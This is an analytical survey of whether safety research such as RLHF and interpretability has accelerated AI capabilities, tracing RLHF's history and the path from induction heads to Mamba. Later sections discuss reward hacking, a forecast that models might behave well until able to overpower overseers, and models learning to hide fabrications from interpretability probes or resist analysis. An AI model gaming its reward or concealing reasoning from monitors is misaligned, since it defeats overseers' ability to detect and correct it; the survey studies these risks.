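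The doubling time has since become shorter, whereas under pure exponential growth it would stay the same. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But the figure also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR (2026) also had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

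*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests the curve's shape more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress on three of the measures had sped up since 2023. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI plotted the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so on that measure the two lines represent a step from one exponential to a faster one. Other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the data could not establish the exact shape. The three measures that showed faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers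 can easily check answers, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found the company was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that percentage from the public report. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, publicly available models could still fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, and only the unreleased models rule this out.

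Whether a speed-up in AI progress recovers the time lost to an earlier capability gain depends on what caused the speed-up. Suppose capability doubles every year at first and then every six months, and someone makes a 1% gain, worth 5 days, before the change. If better AI causes the speed-up, the gain brings both the speed-up and the deadline forward by 5 days, and none of the lost time is recovered. If the speed-up comes on a fixed date for unrelated reasons, the field is still 1% ahead afterwards, but at the new pace that lead is worth only about two and a half days, so half of the lost time is recovered. METR's 80% therefore suggests that earlier capability gains helped cause the recent acceleration, and that the acceleration has recovered little of the time lost to them.

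Forecasters disagree about what comes next. A simple extrapolation in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the one who expected such AI soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

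Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites work inside OpenAI and Google instead of benchmarks. Extrapolated time horizons, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could handle in OpenAI's own data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. METR's own measurements have become less useful here because those above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

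More data may not settle whether growth is hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming vertical, for example when capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to *C* log *C*. Whether the curve becomes vertical depends on how progress behaves at every future level of capability, which measurements over a limited range can't reveal. The paper also considers generation time, the time AI takes to complete one round of improving its successor. If each round takes at least some minimum time, the curve can never become vertical, however large the improvements.

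According to the paper, a minimum is very likely, because training a model or building a chip factory can only get so fast, and growth could plausibly speed up for a while and then settle into a new, much faster exponential. In that case, the hyperbolic column of the table above would be roughly right only during the transition.

A "1% gain in capability" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a measure, because the same progress can be exponential on one measure and linear on its logarithm. Time horizons are a poor measure for this purpose because they could become infinite on the tested tasks while AI still lacked other important abilities.

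Some of the forecasts also rely on theory. Jacob Hilton questioned giving even modest weight, such as more than 5%, to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. A forecaster whose model included such a curve mostly agreed with him about the data but replied that the main reasons for including the curve were conceptual.

### Do large advances slow what follows?

If Christiano is right, a large advance will tend to be followed by a slower period. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term course of AI, reported an early attempt to check this with data on AI and other technologies. The group compared two simple models of progress. In the first, an underlying trend depends only on the date, and individual technologies land a little above or below it. A big advance then has no long-run effect, because slower progress afterward fully offsets it. In the second, advances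 of random size come at random times with no trend to return to, so each one permanently moves up the arrival of every later level of capability.

The group concluded that a large advance did not seem to affect the later percentage rate of progress. This fits the second picture, in which lost progress is not made up later. But the commenter called the work extremely preliminary. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and nobody had analyzed it with rigorous statistics. The commenter also described the result as a failure to find evidence that the size of advances was independent of the time since the last one, which does not show that it was independent.

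The group did not test the version of repayment that the commenter found most realistic, in which possible advances are limited and each one leaves fewer to find. It had set out to explain progress that was not slowing down, and most of its trends were close to exponential. Progress might behave differently when few possible advances remain. The commenter's best guess was still that Christiano was right.

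Conjecture's writers and Christiano disagreed about whether the slow spread of chain-of-thought prompting held back AI progress. Conjecture's writers said that a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew of the technique for years before it spread, and that the delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that it caught on when models became good enough to use it, and that people inside the large companies had discussed it many times. He thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines. If he is right, publishing the technique early would have sped up advanced AI very little, since better models would soon have made it popular anyway. Conjecture's writers thought publicity itself mattered, because more impressive models attract investment sooner, and Christiano accepted that investment was the most likely route for any effect.

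### Is a late year worth more for all safety work?

Nate Soares gives a reason to doubt the other half of the break-even calculation: many people can do some safety work in parallel, but other work has to happen in sequence. In his toy model, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 are five-year projects that can run side by side. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If advanced AI is 26 years away, an advance that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

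Time later on is more valuable mainly because more people work on safety then and have better systems to study. Both help with work that can be done in parallel, such as observing how a model behaves. Soares expects them to help much less with work that needs new concepts, such as a theory of how minds pursue goals. He argues that progress in mathematics and physics has often required a new generation of researchers who learned the existing framework and then replaced it. If alignment needs three such rounds, adding more people won't make them fit into the last five years.

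For sequential work, *v* is close to 1 and the net cost is *d*(1 − *r*). Christiano's example now loses half a year instead of breaking even. In Soares's toy model, an advance that loses two years and gives one back leaves exactly 25 years, the minimum the work needs. An early capability cost also does as much damage as a late one of equal length, because sequential work needs every year from now until the deadline.

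Christiano disagreed with Soares's claim that alignment progress is sequential while capability progress is parallel, and said Soares had offered no real evidence for it. Soares's figures are invented, and his historical examples concern theories, whereas many current safety methods came from experiments. The distinction still helps show who should care whether an early loss is made up later. Someone testing monitors on the latest models may recover some or all of the loss, while someone building a theory from the beginning can recover calendar time at most.

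People also disagree about whether to pause AI development. Tom Davidson, who has modelled how AI could speed up AI research, thinks that almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after GPT-4, and worries that a pause which achieves nothing visible would make a later one less likely. On his view, time in 2023 had very little safety value, which supports a high *v*. Others reply that an early pause would build the institutions and set the precedent for a later one. If so, some of the value of late time would depend on how people had used the early time.

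Christiano now wants developers to slow down. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November 2026, he puts the chance that superintelligence arrives within a year on the current path at about one in three. He argues that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. His lectures that month, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), argue for slowing down now so that it is possible to brake later, when it matters most. This is compatible with his 2023 argument. If superintelligence may be a year away, a capability gain today uses up the valuable time just before it arrives, leaving hardly any time to make up the loss.

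## What does the history of RLHF show?

RLHF has one of the best-documented histories of any safety finding. Its developers published each step, and some of them later argued in public about whether it had done more harm than good. Its commercial value was obvious by early 2023, but people still dispute how much it has improved safety.

### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. That makes it fluent, but gives it no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions:

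1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained the model to imitate them. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to each request. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards answers with high scores.

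As TIME explains, people only have to tell the AI whether it has done what they want, without having to say what that is.

The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. It treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. In the last step, the language model maximises the score minus a penalty:

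R = *r* − β log(π/π₀)

Here π is the probability that the model now gives its answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. On text further from that, the reward model's scores stop being a reliable guide to what people like.

### From a 2015 post to 100 million users

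Christiano wrote his first post on the subject in 2015. One of his early essays, *Efficient feedback*, already contains the main idea. As a model improves, it produces new kinds of answers that people have to rate, which is expensive. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the ratings, and thought comparisons might work better than absolute scores. He wanted to make feedback cheaper because the expense was holding up research on how to control AI.

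The idea had other sources too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) presented the first modern version and cited a long line of work on learning from human ratings, including two earlier papers with the same basic approach. Its contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. From about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify as a formula.

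Christiano wanted to move to language models at once. He tried a prototype in mid-2017 with the models of the time, but the results did not justify a larger version. He had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, and later said his schedule had been about 2.5 times too optimistic. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) presented that version in September 2019. It used 5,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

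A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. It had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Some of the team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products.

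InstructGPT followed in March 2022. In the comparison now cited most often, contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

The comparison measures how much contractors liked the models' responses to requests like those of OpenAI's customers. The small model did not become better than the large one at everything. Reinforcement learning at first made the models worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary text prediction. The gain came largely from getting a model to use abilities it already had, but that was enough to attract people with no interest in safety. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note written soon after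 publication, recommended the work to readers who cared only about capability, because it made a hundredfold reduction in model size possible.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, as Hu reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number. Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023.

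The capability lag was therefore about five and a half years counted from the 2017 paper, but only months counted from product use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users ten months after the InstructGPT paper and two months after its own launch.

Most of the longer lag was a wait for better language models. The inventors wanted to apply the method to language from the start, and they kept working on it. In terms of the earlier model of lags, almost all of the delay was development time, and almost none was a wait for somebody to think of a use. A comparable finding today would not face that delay, because capable language models already exist. The few months after InstructGPT are probably a better guide to its capability lag than the five years before.

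### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT increased AI investment by about $10 billion. He credited most of that to RLHF, which he saw as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano at first found the figure totally unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he guessed would be $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that.

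They still disagreed about the effect of the money. Christiano thought that such an increase might bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer, and he guessed one to four weeks for the release as a whole. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks because he thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go towards advanced AI more directly than most AI investment, and so speed it up three to five times as much. That multiplier has nothing to do with RLHF, and it could account for most of the gap between the two estimates. Habryka also worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

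Christiano also estimated that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called this a wild guess, and it covers his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF. It can't be compared directly with the estimates in weeks, which are about the release of one product, ChatGPT. Estimating RLHF's effect from ChatGPT's would require knowing how much of the product's success depended on RLHF and how soon somebody else would have used the method.

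### Would supervised training have served as well?

Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect to ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. Jan Leike, who took over OpenAI's alignment work in 2021, later made a similar point about capability, saying that the basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT.

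Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, and to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, these preferences correspond to gaps of about 1.0 and 1.73 points. As a rough estimate, if these gaps can be added, reinforcement learning supplied nearly three fifths of the improvement over GPT-3, and imitation supplied the rest.

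That is close to Habryka's guess that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. But contractors' preferences don't measure sales. Many people might have used a chatbot with only two fifths of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 if nothing better was available.

Habryka's main argument was that earlier chatbots had failed as products because they said offensive or controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over such answers. An average preference score might not reflect this advantage, because a company may withdraw a chatbot over a few terrible answers.

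Two failures seem to support him. Meta withdrew its chatbot Galactica after complaints that it made things up. Two weeks later, ChatGPT succeeded with the same basic technology, and The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* attributes the difference to tuning with human feedback. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users. Habryka took it as an example of what a company gets from the next-best method.

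Neither case is a clean test. Galactica and ChatGPT came from different companies and differed in more than their final training. Habryka's account of Sydney relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. A third commenter replied that Sydney often repeated itself, while other models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

Other researchers were also finding supervised ways to use feedback. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people criticise a model's answer in words, the model writes several revisions, and the researchers fine-tune it on the best one. This needs no reinforcement learning, but the model must follow instructions well enough to revise its work. The paper cites InstructGPT among the research that made this possible.

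### Would somebody else have done it soon?

Christiano never doubted that RLHF would happen. He thought that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercial use. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to OpenAI's safety researchers. He did not count Anthropic, since many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

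The published record supports Christiano's view that others would have had the idea. Ziegler and colleagues mention a separate group that was training a language model at the same time with a reward learned from human judgments of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues list similar work on dialogue, translation and story writing. But none of these groups is known to have been preparing a product on the scale of ChatGPT, so the record is weaker evidence of how soon someone would have built one.

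According to Christiano, Anthropic trained a very similar chatbot long before ChatGPT and used it for research without publicizing it, although the company believed a demonstration would help it raise money. If he is right, much of the acceleration came from OpenAI's decision to offer a free public product, and a safety team could have developed RLHF without releasing one.

Habryka pointed out a tension between two claims made by RLHF's supporters. They said that their work did little harm because others would have done it anyway, but they also said that it made a difference. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That is consistent as long as he counts only the effects of the head start for both harms and benefits.

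### When did the safety benefits arrive?

The first clear benefits for ordinary users came with InstructGPT in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

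The improvement was uneven. When not asked to be respectful, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. It was also no less biased. The supervised model was the least toxic of the models compared, though its answers may have been very short or poor. So part of both the safety benefit and the capability cost would have come without reinforcement learning. Christiano thought people could have dealt with most of these everyday problems using cruder methods.

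He valued RLHF more as a base for later methods. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to evaluate work that they could not judge alone. Both need a way to train a model on human judgments that are expensive to collect. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made learned rewards the centre of a plan for aligning AI. By 2021, OpenAI had used RLHF to train models to summarise whole books, and a person cannot easily check such summaries directly. In 2022, its researchers trained models to write critiques that help people find mistakes.

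This work also had to wait for better language models. Christiano had expected debate, and methods that split a task into parts, to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters. He later said he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude, which implies several hundred billion parameters. He considered this the best argument that the early work had achieved little, since safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with small models.

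| Date | Signs of greater capability | Signs of greater safety |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Simulated robots learn from comparisons | People can teach a goal that they cannot write down |
| November 2018 | | A plan to align AI with learned rewards |
| September 2020 | A small model writes better summaries than one ten times its size | |
| 2021 | | Feedback on book summaries that are hard to check |
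| March 2022 | InstructGPT beats a model over 100 times its size | Fabrications fall by about half |
| November 2022 to January 2023 | ChatGPT reaches an estimated 100 million monthly users | |

### Models that learn to please the grader

RLHF rewards a model for what people rate highly, which is not always what is good for them. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues named "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, as a research problem. A year later, in the RLHF paper, Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting new feedback during training to stop their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

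The first language models trained this way had the same problem. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise articles, it mostly copied whole sentences. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some seem to have treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. They preferred the copies even to summaries written by people. Stiennon and colleagues later reduced the mismatch by training their raters more carefully.

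InstructGPT had a milder version of this problem. OpenAI had told contractors to reward humility, and the model learned to hedge. When it was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Such behaviour is more worrying in more capable models. In 2023, Christiano expected that systems trained for high reward would sometimes behave well until they could overpower their overseers, and then abruptly switch to gaming the reward.

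Any training that rewards a score, not just RLHF, can teach a model to game that score, even if the training uses automatic tests and no human raters. Some safety researchers worked on human feedback partly to move companies away from automatic rewards, which they considered worse. People have also blamed RLHF for problems it did not cause. One widely discussed post attributed a model's repetitive answers to RLHF, but the model had received only supervised training.

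These problems reduce the safety benefit of RLHF but don't add to its capability cost, because a model can game its grader without being more capable. Christiano thought RLHF would help researchers produce such failures in weak models, where they could study and fix them. A model that cheats but cannot yet do serious damage is therefore a warning, but it is also close to what he hoped researchers would have to study.

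### The pattern depends on which benefit counts

The capability cost arrived between November 2022 and January 2023, if we date it by ChatGPT's success and the investment that followed, but the safety benefit has no single date.

| Safety benefit | First observed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Better everyday behaviour | March 2022 | Benefits first, by eight to ten months |
| A base for research on harder oversight | 2021 | Benefits first, but this compares early uptake with a mature cost |
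| Less risk of catastrophe from AI that people cannot supervise | Not yet | Costs first |

If we count the InstructGPT comparison itself as the first sign of the capability cost, that cost appeared in the same paper as the better everyday behaviour. One would expect this from a method whose safety goal is also what customers want.

For people whose main concern is catastrophe, the capability costs of RLHF have so far come first. Those costs may still have been small. If Habryka is right about both ChatGPT's impact and RLHF's share of it, RLHF brought advanced AI at least four to eight weeks closer, before any allowance for others doing the same. Christiano's figures imply much less. But in his November 2026 interview with Patel, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year. If it does, the largest benefit he hoped for from RLHF has very little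 time left to appear.

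## What does the history of interpretability show?

RLHF directly produces a model that customers prefer, whereas interpretability produces explanations, which somebody has to turn into a design, a training method or a monitor before they affect capability or safety. Interpretability's best-documented route to capability begins with induction heads, circuits in a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text.

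### Induction heads

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information between tokens, giving more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. Anthropic researchers first described induction heads in 2021, in transformers with only two layers. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later.

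The circuit needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it. "Potter" now carries a record that it followed "Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", the induction head searches for tokens with that record. It finds "Potter" and makes the model more likely to write "Potter" next.

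The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, in the geometric mean, at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same short period. Standard one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never made the jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models made the jump too.

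In small models, removing the induction heads eliminated much of the in-context learning. The researchers did not run this experiment on their largest models, where the evidence was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed all the induction heads from three somewhat larger models, still tiny by current standards, and tested them on artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

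The 2022 paper's stated aim was safety. The researchers hoped that understanding a model's internal structure would help people fix safety problems systematically and anticipate new ones. They also thought the sudden jump was worth studying because dangerous behaviour might appear just as suddenly.

### H3 and Hyena

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. State space models are a cheaper alternative. They carry forward a running summary of the text, called the state, and update it at each token:

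*x*ᵢ = A*x*ᵢ₋₁ + B*u*ᵢ
*y*ᵢ = C*x*ᵢ + D*u*ᵢ

Here *u* is the input, *x* is the state and *y* is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which then stay the same for every token, so the model can process a whole text with the fast Fourier transform, using computation proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* tokens. But in 2022, these models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

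*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction head test, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and has to produce 2 when "a" appears again. Fu and colleagues cited the induction-heads paper for the claim that such skills explain most in-context learning. Existing state space models did poorly on both tests, so the team designed a layer, H3, to add the missing abilities. One part of H3 stores recent tokens, another keeps a token for the rest of the text, and multiplying signals together lets the layer compare tokens.

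| Design | Induction head test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. H3 closed most of the gap with attention.

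For a text of 8,192 tokens, *n*² is about 67 million, which is 630 times *n* log₂ *n* (8,192 × 13, or 106,496). The practical gain is much smaller because these counts leave out constant factors and the speed of real hardware. Fu and colleagues note that an Nvidia A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations a second with its special matrix-multiplication units but only 20 to 40 trillion without them, and standard Fourier-transform software could not use those units. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) found that a later design, Hyena, ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention at about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. The formula alone would suggest a factor of about 4,000 at 64,000 tokens.

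Earlier state space models already had the compute saving, so it did not come from interpretability. Induction heads helped researchers find what those models lacked, and so helped make the more efficient design good enough to consider using. That contribution shrinks if a model keeps some attention. Fu and colleagues also tested hybrids in which two layers used attention. The H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, which was better than the transformer, but a hybrid built on Gated State Spaces reached 19.8. H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces was therefore 0.2 points in the hybrids, compared with 3.0 points without attention.

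Hyena followed in February 2023. Poli and colleagues extended the induction and recall tests and used them to identify which properties of attention a replacement would need. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation, but they did not test language models above a billion parameters. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the post that started the discussion in which Baker and Chan disagreed, Poli and colleagues thanked "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers" in their acknowledgements.

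H3 appeared less than ten months after the induction-heads paper, and Hyena about eleven months after it. These are dates of uptake, as defined earlier. Chan's verdict was about what happened after uptake, and he added that he knew of no such advance that had "persisted with scaling". He thought this was usually how attempts to build extra structure into neural networks turned out. Attention is an obvious exception, and a reply in the thread listed a few others, including residual connections, which let information skip past layers.

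Chan did not take this as proof that interpretability was harmless, and he thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

### How much does Mamba owe to induction heads?

Later results support Chan's verdict on H3 itself. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) compared H3 hybrids with Pythia, a family of ordinary transformers, on standard tests. The H3 hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters averaged 58.0%, while the Pythia model with 2.8 billion averaged 59.1%. H3 was also behind at the three smaller sizes. The comparison is imperfect because the models split text into tokens differently, but it does not show H3's early lead over transformers.

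Mamba did better, with its 2.8-billion-parameter version averaging 63.3%, ahead of a Pythia model more than twice as large. It also generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. Gu and Dao described it as the first model without attention to match a strong modern transformer recipe, a comparison they tested up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

Mamba has a traceable link to the induction-heads work. Tri Dao worked on all three designs, and Mamba's basic block simplifies H3's by combining it with another standard component. Gu and Dao also used an induction-heads task as one of two tests to guide the design. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved this task perfectly on sequences of more than a million. No other method they tried worked beyond twice the training length.

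But the main new idea came largely from elsewhere. In earlier state space models, the same matrices applied to every token, so the model could not choose what to remember. Mamba calculates some of these values from the current token, which lets it keep one token and ignore the next. Gu and Dao call this selection and show that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of it:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ

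The gate *g* depends on the current token *x*. When *g* is near 0, the memory *h* stays as it was, and when *g* is near 1, the new token replaces it.

Gu and Dao also disputed part of the explanation behind H3, the argument that its multiplications let a model respond to the content of a text. They tested this with selective copying, in which a model must remember certain tokens that appear at irregular intervals and ignore the rest.

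| Surrounding design | Accuracy without selection | Accuracy with selection |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

On selective copying, selection alone raises accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%, while H3's design alone raises it only to 57.0%. Selective copying is a version of an older test for recurrent networks. H3's multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier attempt to make attention more efficient, and Fu and colleagues credited associative recall to a source other than the induction-heads paper. Researchers who wanted better state space models therefore had other ways to discover that their models were bad at recall. The induction-heads paper probably helped them notice sooner, but these papers give no evidence that it brought Mamba forward by years.

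Since 2024, developers have built larger hybrids, such as AI21's Jamba (2024), that combine Mamba-type layers with attention. The discovery of induction heads slightly influenced Mamba, but it did not influence attention, which is older. The practice of keeping a few attention layers was also in use by the time of H3. Chan's verdict therefore needs only a small correction. One descendant of H3 has lasted, but the idea that most distinguishes it from H3 has other origins.

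This line of work may also have a drawback unrelated to capability. Researchers developed most interpretability tools for transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, points out that Mamba raises questions which that work did not address, such as how a model stores information in its state. Researchers have adapted some tools to Mamba, with varying success. If developers move away from transformers, researchers will have to check whether some of their earlier findings hold for the new designs.

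### Using interpretability to train models

Several research groups, each with its own aims, contributed to the work that led from induction heads to Mamba. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use its tools directly in training, a plan it set out in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026.

Ordinary training adjusts a model to fit each example, and the model learns everything the example contains. Goodfire illustrates this with a text that does simple arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's proposed alternative has three steps:

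1. Break the planned change to the model into the features it would affect.
2. Label the features in ordinary language, for instance as arithmetic or pirate speech.
3. Keep the changes that people want and discard the others.

Simply deleting the pirate part does not work, because the model then learns the same behaviour another way. Goodfire writes that some algorithms avoid this, though its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a written set of principles would inspect every example and decide what the trained model should learn from it.

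Goodfire expects the same method to allow closer control over a model's values and to let the model learn from fewer examples, because a written comment contains far more information than a score. It also expects "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement from the same computing power. If so, the capability gain would be general, unlike a reduction in one kind of error. Goodfire says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence or AI that improves itself, but other developers could use the same methods for either.

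Its first example is the experiment described earlier, in which a version of Gemma made things up much less often. The reward came from a probe that reads a model's activations, the numbers passing through it as it runs. The model could learn to hide fabrications from the probe instead of making fewer of them, so Goodfire attached the probe to a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes each answer, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Since the copy never changes, the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own internals. It could still learn to write fabrications that do not show up in the copy's activations.

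Goodfire reports that this held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe also still detected fabrications when attached to the newly trained model, which surprised the company.

Critics doubt that this will last. Some call training against an interpretability tool "the most forbidden technique", because training a model to satisfy a detector may keep the same bad reasoning in a form that the detector misses. They argue that breaking an update into labelled features solves the problem only if people can interpret the whole update. Otherwise, the training pressure shifts to the parts they do not understand. One commenter, who took no position on Goodfire, offered human compassion as a counterexample. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain seems to connect reward to its own internal beliefs, and compassion does not normally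 fade with age. This suggests that a stable arrangement is possible, but it does not show that anyone knows how to build one in a language model.

Goodfire accepts that using interpretability in training is in tension with using it as an independent check on the finished model. It suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. Goodfire puts most of its hope in AI agents that investigate a model with many tools. It concedes that all these solutions are still hypothetical, and that tools that rely on the same assumptions about how models store concepts could fail together.

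The evidence for those agents is not yet encouraging. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 research in which current tools for reading a model's internals gave investigating agents no clear advantage over studying its behaviour. They also warn that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. The Gemma experiment does not test that risk well, because it concerned one kind of error in a small model that had no evident reason to conceal anything.

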